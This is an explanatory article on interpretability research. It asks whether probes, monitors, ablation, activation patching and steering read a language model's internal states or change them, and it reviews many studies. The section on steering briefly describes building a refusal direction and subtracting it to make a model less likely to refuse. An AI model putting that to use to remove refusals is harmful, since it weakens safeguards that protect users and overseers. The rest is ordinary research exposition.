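# Whether interpretability probes and monitors read a model's internal state or change it

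## What it means to read a state and what it means to change one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and anyone who runs it can inspect the intermediate numbers. Researchers can copy some of these numbers and decode them, often with a probe, a small model that uses the copied numbers to predict some property of the input, such as its sentiment or language. They can also change some of the numbers partway through the computation and observe the effect on the output. A monitor is a probe or other reading tool that runs on a model in use to flag or predict its behaviour.

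Researchers make claims about what a network contains or does both by reading its states and by changing them. Either method can mislead them, because a finding may come from the method rather than the network. How this happens depends on how the network runs and where researchers apply their tools.

### How a run produces states

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update from it and adds the update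 on. If hₗ stands for the vectors after layer l, then Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

with a rescaling step left out for simplicity. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The highest score marks the most likely next token.

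A state, also called an activation, is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position during a run. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 9,600 states. Each state contains 896 numbers in the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B and tens of thousands in some large models.

Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the state at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. They observe that information one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a state can contain information that no later layer uses. They also observe that the individual numbers in a state have no special significance, because one could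 rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore tend to look for a property along a direction, that is, in a weighted sum of all the numbers in the state, more than in any single number.

The order of computation also determines which states a change can affect. Changing the state at layer 10 and position 7 does not affect layers 1 to 9. Later layers compute from the altered state at position 7 and the positions after it, but not at earlier positions, because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions.

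### Where code attaches

A researcher can access a model's states without rebuilding the model. PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, lets users register a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen layer finishes. The hook receives the layer's input and output. If it returns a new value, that value replaces the layer's output; otherwise the run continues. More specialised tools also use hooks. TransformerLens, one of several that *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) reviews, has its own implementation of the transformer with built-in hook points, where a function can read or modify a state.

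*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) separates reading a model's state from changing it more formally. It treats the model as a graph of computing steps and lets a researcher's code connect to it through "getters", which copy values out of the model, and "setters", which put values back in. An experiment alters the model's state only if it uses a setter. In the paper's example, a few lines of code set three neurons in one MLP of Llama-3.1-8B to the value 10 while the model processes the words "The truth is the". The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

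A passive read copies a model's internal state without changing the run, so the output stays the same. An intervention replaces or alters that state during a run. Probing needs only passive reads, whereas ablation, activation patching and steering are interventions.

### Four operations

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, saves the states at some layer, and fits a small classifier to predict the labels from them. Researchers usually use a linear probe, ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the state, W and b are fitted, and g turns the result into a prediction. The model's own weights stay frozen. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the property can be decoded from the state, provided the classifier has not just memorised its examples, which researchers check with control tasks.

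A researcher ablates a component of a model by replacing its output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input, and then measures how much worse the model performs. A researcher can also ablate a single direction w by subtracting from the state h the part that lies along w: h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this kind of removal to test whether the language model BERT's predictions depend on a property, such as a word's part of speech, that a probe can decode from its states.

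Activation patching replaces a state, or part of one, with its value from a run on a different input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with capital cities. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" (the source input) and saves its states, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" (the base input) with one state swapped for its saved value from the France run. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, the swapped state carried something that the model uses to name the capital. Whole-state patching copies the entire state at a site and involves no learning. Other methods, such as distributed alignment search, learn which part of the state to copy.

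Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector v to its states, h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average state on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average state on prompts that it answers. Adding this vector makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to.

### Whether the measurement alters the run

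A tool might change the model it examines, which raises two separate questions. The first is whether measuring a model alters its run. The second is whether the effect of a deliberate alteration shows how the network works or is only a product of the alteration.

An exact test of whether a measurement disturbs a model is to run the model on the same input with and without the reading code and compare all the logits. Comparing only the chosen token could miss a small disturbance that shifts every score but leaves the same token on top. If all the logits match, the read was passive on that input.

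This is worth doing even when the code looks harmless. The PyTorch version of the "truth" and "lie" demonstration is a hook that returns nothing, but it still changes the output because it overwrites the three values in place, in the memory that the layer is about to use. A reading tool that did this by mistake would be an intervention, though its author would think it only read the state.

The comparison can also wrongly suggest that a probe changed the model when the difference came from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add a list of numbers affects the last digits of the sum. Fast software chooses that order based on the size of the job. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore yield different tokens alone and in a batch with other prompts, even when the model always takes its top-scoring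 token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs also varied with the type and number of graphics processors, and that 32-bit arithmetic brought the variation close to zero. A fair test of a reading tool therefore holds the hardware, the batch and the numerical precision fixed.

A probe fitted while the model is still training needs a separate precaution, because the probe's error signal could flow back and change the model's weights. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and fitted them to image classifiers, sometimes while the classifiers were still learning. They point out that one line of code blocks the error signal, and they compare the resulting probes to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once.

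### What a deliberate alteration shows

An intervention is meant to change the model's output, so comparing outputs with and without it settles nothing. The hard question is what the difference means.

A network small enough to check by hand shows why researchers intervene. Its state has two numbers, a and b, and its output is 3a. The value of b is 1 when the input is a question and 0 otherwise. For one question, the state is (2, 1), so the output is 6. A probe that reads b will identify questions perfectly. The table shows the output and the probe's reading under each operation, with (4, 0) as the source state for patching.

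| Operation | State | Output | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a passive read | (2, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| Ablation: set b to zero | (2, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| Ablation: set a to zero | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Patching b alone | (2, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| Patching the whole state | (4, 0) | 12 | 0 |
| Steering: add 5 to b | (2, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| Steering: add 1 to a | (3, 1) | 9 | 1 |

The probe correctly shows that the network holds the information that the input is a question. But changing b does not change the output, so the network does not use that information here. More probing could not have revealed this, because the probe would also score 100 per cent on a second network with the same states whose output is 3a + b. Only an intervention distinguishes the two. Setting b to zero changes the second network's output from 7 to 6 and leaves the first network's output unchanged. Unused information like this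 is to be expected in a transformer, because information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it.

Interventions look decisive in this example because only one multiplication lies between the state and the output. Put a little more machinery there and the picture changes. CS 221M's *interventions*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford University, has a network that computes the larger of two numbers x and y. Its first layer holds four units:

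- A is x − y, or zero if that is negative.
- B is y − x, or zero if that is negative.
- C is x.
- D is y.

The next layer computes E = y − 100A and F = x − 100B, again setting negative results to zero, and the output is E + F. For the inputs 3 and 5, A is 0 and B is 2, so E is 5. F is set to zero because 3 − 200 is negative. The output is 5, which is correct.

Ablating B by setting it to zero stops it from suppressing F, which comes out as 3, and the network outputs 8, which is neither of the inputs. From this result alone, a researcher would say that B lowers the output by 3, which is true of this run but poorly describes B's function. In this network, a zero at B means that y is not the larger number, and zeros at both A and B mean that x and y are equal. No input could produce those zeros while C and D hold 3 and 5, as they still do here.

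Patching does better on the same units. We can copy the values of A and B together from a run on the inputs 8 and 2, where A is 6 and B is 0, into the run on 3 and 5. E then drops to zero, and F and the output are both 3. This is what we would expect if A and B jointly record which input is larger, because the patched values would then make the network output x. No input could produce this patched state either, since A being 6 means that x exceeds y by 6, while C and D still hold 3 and 5. So a result can be informative even when the state is impossible, but a clean numerical effect is not enough to make it so.

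In both runs, the network's own weights computed the output after the alteration, so the network produced the 8 as much as it produced the 3. The runs differ in whether they show how the network works when nothing is altered, and nobody has a large language model's wiring diagram to check that against. Some published results are already hard to interpret for this reason. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a sentiment experiment in which patching a single learned direction scored 109.8 per cent, on a scale where patching the whole state scores exactly 100. Patching part of the state therefore moved the output further than patching all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz ask whether the excess in such cases comes from the network or the method.

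Researchers have taken three views of what probes and interventions show, and one can hold more than one of them. The oldest, held by Alain and Bengio, is that a probe, a classifier fitted to copied states, measures information present in the network without disturbing it, as a thermometer measures heat. Elazar and colleagues, and the linguist and interpretability researcher Aryaman Arora in *The Hittite problem*, hold that only an intervention shows what information a model uses, because a probe shows only that the model could use it. The third view is that interventions can produce their own effects. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that an intervention can do this by activating a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute much of the excess effect of learned interventions to the objective used to train them.

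## The view that a probe reads what is there

A linear probe works on saved copies of a model's states, so fitting it cannot affect the run. For a yes-or-no property, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state h, adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weight vector w gives the reading direction, the direction in state space along which the probe decodes the property. After fitting w and b, the researcher tests the probe on held-out states, which were not used in the fitting. If the probe classifies 95 per cent of them correctly, a flat boundary through state space places 95 per cent of them on the side that matches their label. This is a geometric fact about the states and would be true even if nobody had fitted a probe.

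Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a probe is a convex problem, so the search for the best weights cannot get stuck at an inferior solution.

Alain and Bengio came to probes through a puzzle about information. The mutual information I(X; Y) between two quantities is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. By the data processing inequality, if Z is computed from Y alone, and Y from X, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). So no layer of an image classifier can add information about the picture. Yet when they fitted linear probes at successive depths of the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99 per cent at the input to 51 per cent about three-quarters of the way through and 31 per cent near the output. This happened even though training had directly pushed only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

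Their explanation compares a photograph of a lion with the same photograph written out as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognise the lion in time to run. They argue that a network turns information into a convenient form, and that a linear probe measures how convenient the form has become at each layer. This is the strongest argument for the view, because the probe measures something real without changing the model.

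### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe's score also depends on what the probe itself can learn. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs could fit random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless. Testing on held-out data only partly solves this problem, because many of the same words appear in the training and test sentences. A probe that can recognise the word "dog" from the language model's state, and has memorised that "dog" is a noun, will score well on new sentences even if the model does not represent nouns as a category.

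Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying each word and recalling its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 45 possible tags. An MLP probe is a small neural network with its own hidden layer.

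| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on real tags. But the large MLP can reach 92.8 per cent by memorising random tags, so its 97.3 per cent on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was then the usual way to restrain a probe, lowered the large MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large MLP did slightly better on the random version than on the real one (93.0 against 92.3 per cent).

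Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, barely above the 96.3 it scored on an untrained network. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0) or the untrained network (20.6). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and that the probe relies on it more there. They propose thinking of probes as "craftspeople", whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials, rather than as thermometers, the image Alain and Bengio used.

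The control task has critics. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, observe that a lookup table is the ideal solution to the task, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to prefer such probes, since knowing a language involves a good deal of memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seemed misleading. Its method, which replaces the usual classifier with a prompt, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags and so looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's argument assumes that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, but the task requires identifying each word as well as memorising its tag, and the model's states do identify the words.

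Selectivity is therefore best taken as a measure of how much of a score memorisation could explain. It does not show how the probe reached its answers on the real task. Barez and colleagues still present it as a baseline for probes in 2026, and recent work fits the control to the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only where in the reasoning a state came from. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, on which guessing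 scores 0.5. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B.

Probes also need to be tested on an untrained network, because random layers can make a property easier to decode. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit classifier before any training and found that probe error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across its random layers. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six randomly initialised models passed the threshold its authors had previously used as evidence that a model had learned a conserved physical quantity. In such cases the probe reads the states correctly, but it is a mistake to attribute the result to training.

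### Why presence alone says little

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, which would apply even to a perfect probe. BERT, which they studied, computes its states from the sentence by a fixed function, so the states cannot hold more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same states (a later section takes up the proof that exact states determine the input), then one could in principle recover the sentence from the states, so they cannot hold less either. With T for the grammatical property and S for the sentence,

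I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

The equation holds for every property of the sentence, including ones that BERT never uses. Fitting a probe to find out whether the information is present is therefore pointless, because the equation already gives the answer.

They also conclude that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. A probe's average error, measured in bits, is never lower than the uncertainty about the property being probed that remains once the state is known, so a better probe gives a closer estimate of the mutual information. They reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a state that encodes structure and a probe that has learned the task as a "false dichotomy", because the two are the same in information theory.

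Their measurements compare BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech falls from 3.61 bits to 0.39 given the fastText vector, and to 0.23 given BERT's state. BERT reduced this uncertainty more than fastText did in only five of the eleven languages tested. Its advantage was larger for grammatical relations between words, but even in English, where it was greatest, it was only 12 per cent of the starting uncertainty.

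Pimentel and colleagues found that in Turkish, BERT's state left more uncertainty about parts of speech than fastText did, 0.36 bits against 0.23. This is impossible under their theory, because BERT's state determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. They explain that their probes, trained on limited data, could not find all the information that was there. So even they were measuring what a particular probe could extract, and they end by asking for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

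### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that fits. They start by fixing a family V of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a property Y, given a state h, is the lowest average error that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | h) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[h](Y)

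Here f[h](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct answer after seeing h. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a limit that the family may approach without reaching.) H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the predictor sees nothing and can only guess from how common each answer is. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | h)

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with fixed Gaussian noise, V-information is the total variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains.

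A small example shows how much the two kinds of information can differ. Suppose a state contains two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the property is whether their signs match. The state determines the property, so the mutual information is one bit. But a linear probe that raises its score for (+1, +1) must lower it by the same amount for (−1, −1), which has the same label. The best it can do is assign a probability of 50 per cent every time, so the linearly usable information is zero. Now suppose the next layer adds the product of the two numbers to the state. A linear probe can decode the property perfectly from the product, so the usable information rises to one bit, although the layer has added no new information about the input.

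Computation can therefore create usable information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an intercepted encrypted message contains the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but a reader without the key can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about states that encode a property in a highly nonlinear form.

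The distinction between total and usable information answers the objection that finding information in a layer is trivial, and explains much of the dispute about probe size. A very large probe estimates roughly the total information, which the input fixes in advance, whereas a linear probe estimates the linearly usable information, which varies from layer to layer because of what the network computes. The falling error rates that Alain and Bengio found across the layers of ResNet-50 reflect a rise in linearly usable information.

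The choice of linear probes still needs defending. One argument is that a transformer's attention and MLP modules begin by multiplying the rescaled state by a matrix, so a linear readout resembles the network's own first step. But the modules then apply nonlinear steps, so a network can use a property that no linear probe finds. A linear probe may therefore fail because the state lacks the property or because the property can't be read linearly, and a stronger probe on the same frozen states can help to distinguish the two. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) used this approach on the image model DINOv3-base, whose linear probes did worse on intense physical events than on moderate ones. A two-layer MLP probe and a small transformer probe showed the same decline, which suggests that the cause lies in the states rather than in the linearity of the probe.

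Another difficulty is that researchers who follow a model through training usually fit a new probe at each checkpoint, so the probe changes along with the model. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) instead fix 256 random directions at the start and never adjust them, so any change in what the directions detect comes from the model's states. They check how well each direction predicts which inputs will be difficult for the finished model. Fixed directions are weak probes, however. In a model that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, a single direction explained on average 2.8 per cent of the variation in difficulty before training and 6.4 per cent after it. In an image classifier, the directions explained barely more after training than before.

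### When the measurement changes the model

All the probes described so far worked on frozen states. Some researchers instead test what a model has learned by training it further on a new task, which changes its weights and therefore its states. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, then fine-tuned it on a small dataset where the correct output was the gravitational force. They reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should readily apply it to this task after a few examples. But the forces the fine-tuned model predicted followed nonsensical laws, which differed for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned piecemeal rules for predicting orbits.

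Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and attributed the result to the fine-tuning. Their method, PhyIP, freezes the trained model, copies its states and fits a single linear probe that maps those states to a physical quantity at the next time step. They use the same probe at every time step so that it can't be fitted separately to each part of an orbit. They then test it on simulations with settings, such as the star's mass, outside the model's training range. Finally, a program searches for a short formula that matches the probe's output.

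On 50 such sets of orbits, a transformer with 109 million parameters gave these results for the force:

| Method | Are the model's weights changed? | Average error (%) | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | No | 65.2 | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on frozen states (PhyIP) | No | 24.5 | 0.91 |
| MLP probe on frozen states | No | 22.5 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | Last layer only | 45.3 | 0.65 |
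| Fine-tuning the whole model | Yes | 81.5 | 0.05 |

The formula search on the frozen probe's output recovered a 1/r² term, as in Newton's inverse-square law, along with residual terms. On the fully fine-tuned model, the search returned a complicated expression of nested sines.

Internò and colleagues then looked for the damage by comparing states before and after full fine-tuning. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of states have the same geometry up to rotation and overall scale, and near 0 when they have little in common. CKA stayed near 1.0 in the early blocks and fell below 0.2 in the deep ones, where the weights had changed by about 10 per cent. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with a planet's speed and with its distance from the star dropped by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass held steady. Every star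 in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the authors argue that training on such narrow data discarded quantities that were no longer needed.

Fine-tuned results, seen alone, can also mislead in the other direction, by making the original model appear to have knowledge that it acquired only during the test. In a simulation of supernova explosions, none of the models had learned to predict the next step well, and the frozen linear probe failed as expected, with an average error of 140 per cent and a correlation of 0.21. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent and raised the correlation to 0.71.

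The study supports its central claim about fine-tuning well, but some of its wider claims go too far. It groups MLP probes with fine-tuning as "invasive" methods, but its MLP probe worked on frozen states, so it could not have altered them, and it did about as well as the linear probe on orbits. Hewitt and Liang identified the risk with a strong probe, which is that it computes part of the answer itself. The study also chose which block to probe by performance on the same 50 test sets, which somewhat inflates the frozen probe's results, and it has no untrained-network baseline.

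They offer a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to work on good physics models:

probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + a small term for the length of the time step

Here ε is the model's own prediction error, K measures how sharply the physical quantity curves, Var(x) is the spread of physical conditions, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the model predicts well and the quantity is close to linear, the probe must do well. But the formula gives only an upper bound, and the probe's error can be small even when the bound is large. The formula therefore does not support the authors' further claim that a probe fails when the model predicts badly.

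These results also do not fully refute Vafa and colleagues, who asked what the model tends to learn from a few new examples. The force can be linearly decodable from a model's states without the model using it to adapt. Vafa and colleagues had already noted that when many quantities are decodable from a model's states, standard probes cannot show which of them the model uses.

### What a successful probe establishes

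If a linear probe predicts a property more accurately than it performs on control tasks, and more accurately than a probe trained on an untrained network, this supports the claim that the property is linearly decodable from the states at the probed layer, on inputs like those in the test set. Naming the property still requires care, because the probe may have detected something that only accompanies it.

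*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe on an early layer decoded how much of a task remained with an R² of 0.95, and more powerful probes did far better on the true labels than on shuffled ones. The researchers then kept the images the same but changed the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". The arm in the images was now making no progress on the stated task, but the probe's output hardly changed, so the probe had apparently been decoding how far along the movement looked.

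The researchers retrained the probe at a deeper layer, with examples of swapped instructions labelled as no progress. R² fell to 0.33, but the new probe responded to the swap, so the states at that layer carry information about whether the instruction fits the scene. The robot did not act on this information. In a separate test with fruit, the researchers swapped the target's name in ten episodes, and in all ten the arm reached for the original fruit. Attempts to steer the robot by moving its states along a probe's reading direction also failed.

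As with the two-number network in the previous section, even a better probe could not have revealed that the robot ignores this information. *The Objective Decides* (2026) therefore pairs each probe of a physics model with an intervention, and accepts the result only if a probe fitted to shuffled labels and a change along a random direction both give results near zero. Elazar and colleagues had already developed amnesic probing for the same reason.

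## The view that only an intervention shows what a model uses

Millière and Buckner use an analogy for probing that finds information a model does not use. If someone threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it.

The view that only an intervention shows what a model uses comes from interventionism, an account of causation in the philosophy of science. Interventionism holds that X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable stays fixed. Neural networks suit this account unusually well because a researcher can do something that is impossible with a patient or a brain: run the same input twice, change one state in the second run, and know that everything the network computed before that point was the same.

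The hard part is changing one property alone, because the same state carries information about many properties. The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out in 2023 what a good test would need. She proposes three criteria for saying that a set of states represents a property:

- Information: the states carry information about the property, which a successful probe can show.
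- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a state could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

To test whether a model uses a property, Harding asks for an intervention that makes probes for that property less certain while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The probes stand in for the later layers, since nobody knows how those layers read the property. If the output then gets worse "in an expected way", the model was using the property.

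An example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. If the model stores whether the subject is singular, erasing that information should leave the two verbs at about 50 per cent each. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent, its performance may have dropped just as much, but it still has the information that the subject is singular, so the intervention has damaged something else.

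### Removing a property

For amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues removed properties with an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher fits a linear classifier that predicts the property from the model's states, then subtracts from every state the part that lies along the directions the classifier uses. Another classifier might still predict the property from other directions, so the researcher fits a new one to what remains and repeats the subtraction. The process stops when the latest classifier is no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. The researcher then passes the cleaned states to the rest of the model.

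Removing many directions would harm a model whatever those directions encoded. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed an equal number of random directions. The table gives their results for the last layer of BERT, where each state has 768 numbers. In this experiment, the input included the words BERT had to identify, and it identified 94 per cent of them correctly before any directions were removed.

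| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Words correct, property removed (%) | Words correct, random directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
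| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not track a property's importance to the model. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property was about 0.09 (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence, because with six properties a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The correlation also does not account for the random control. Ranking the properties by how much more the model's accuracy fell than under random removal gives a correlation of 0.58, which is also inconclusive.

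The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a probe finds them far more often than chance, yet removing them did not hurt BERT's predictions at all. One such case shows that a model need not use what a probe can decode. But the result holds only for the layer tested. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target words and removed the same properties from earlier layers, phrase starts mattered most at layers 5 and 7, and phrase ends at layer 6. BERT may stop using this information before the last layer.

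The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence of what the model uses, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its final step. If INLP had removed only the property, accuracy should have recovered. It did for coarse parts of speech (97.3 per cent) but not for grammatical relations (73.8 per cent), so INLP had removed other information along with the grammatical relations.

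Coarse part of speech also comes closest to meeting Harding's demand for an expected kind of failure, since a model without that information would be expected to predict the wrong kind of word. With the target words hidden, removing the information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent and on determiners, such as "the", from 82.3 to 16.6. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

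INLP is still imprecise. Harding points out that it defeats only linear probes, so the later layers may still be able to read the property nonlinearly. It may also erase other properties that share the removed directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, note that INLP makes random changes to the states, and show that two newer methods are more selective. One of them, LEACE, is designed to make the smallest change that defeats every linear probe.

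Later layers can also rebuild what INLP removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the target words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. So if removing a property from an early layer has no effect, the model may still use that property after later layers rebuild it.

### Swapping one value for another

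Activation patching replaces a property's value instead of erasing it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use a landmark as the property. The base prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the source prompt is "The Louvre is in". The researcher copies one saved activation from the source run into the base run, lets the later layers recompute, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this at different sites shows where the model processes the landmark.

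The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment tests. If the source is "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays the same and the language changes, so patching finds where the model represents the language. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in ..." finds where it represents which fact to recall. Ablation can't separate these, because zeroing a component removes everything it carries. But patching can't detect anything that the two prompts share. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that only establishes that the answer is a country.

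Patching also allows a more demanding prediction than ablation does. Many kinds of damage could stop the model from answering "Rome", but very few would make it answer "Paris", since a language model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. Getting the predicted new answer is therefore much stronger evidence for a hypothesis than losing the old one, because it would be much more surprising if the hypothesis were false.

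This advantage has two limits. If the model can only answer yes or no, arbitrary damage may produce the predicted answer half the time. A large patch can also produce the predicted answer without showing anything about how the model handles landmarks. Copying the whole final-layer state at the last position always produces "Paris", because the model computes its answer from that state alone.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, apply the same standard to tools that decode states. They argue that if a tool has correctly identified a feature as references to Paris, increasing that feature should make the model's text mention Paris more often. They tested probes and three other kinds of tool on four language models, using ten topics, such as coffee, chess and snow, and open-ended prompts that could lead to any of them. Success varied across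 features and models. Interventions strong enough to work often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that probes did poorly partly because they had learned spurious correlations. Another possible explanation is that a probe can read a property correctly along a direction that does not work for changing it.

### When a state is wrong

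Harding's third criterion leads to a different kind of prediction, that an intervention will improve the output. She imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would change BERT's internal state until probes read "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping their readings of other properties the same. If the explanation is right, BERT should then give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. Success would be persuasive because random damage to the state will seldom correct a mistake.

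A probe score alone cannot show that a state is wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) illustrates this with a person wearing prism glasses, who at first reaches to the left of an object that is really to the right. The person's internal states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, and the error appears only in how the person acts on that information.

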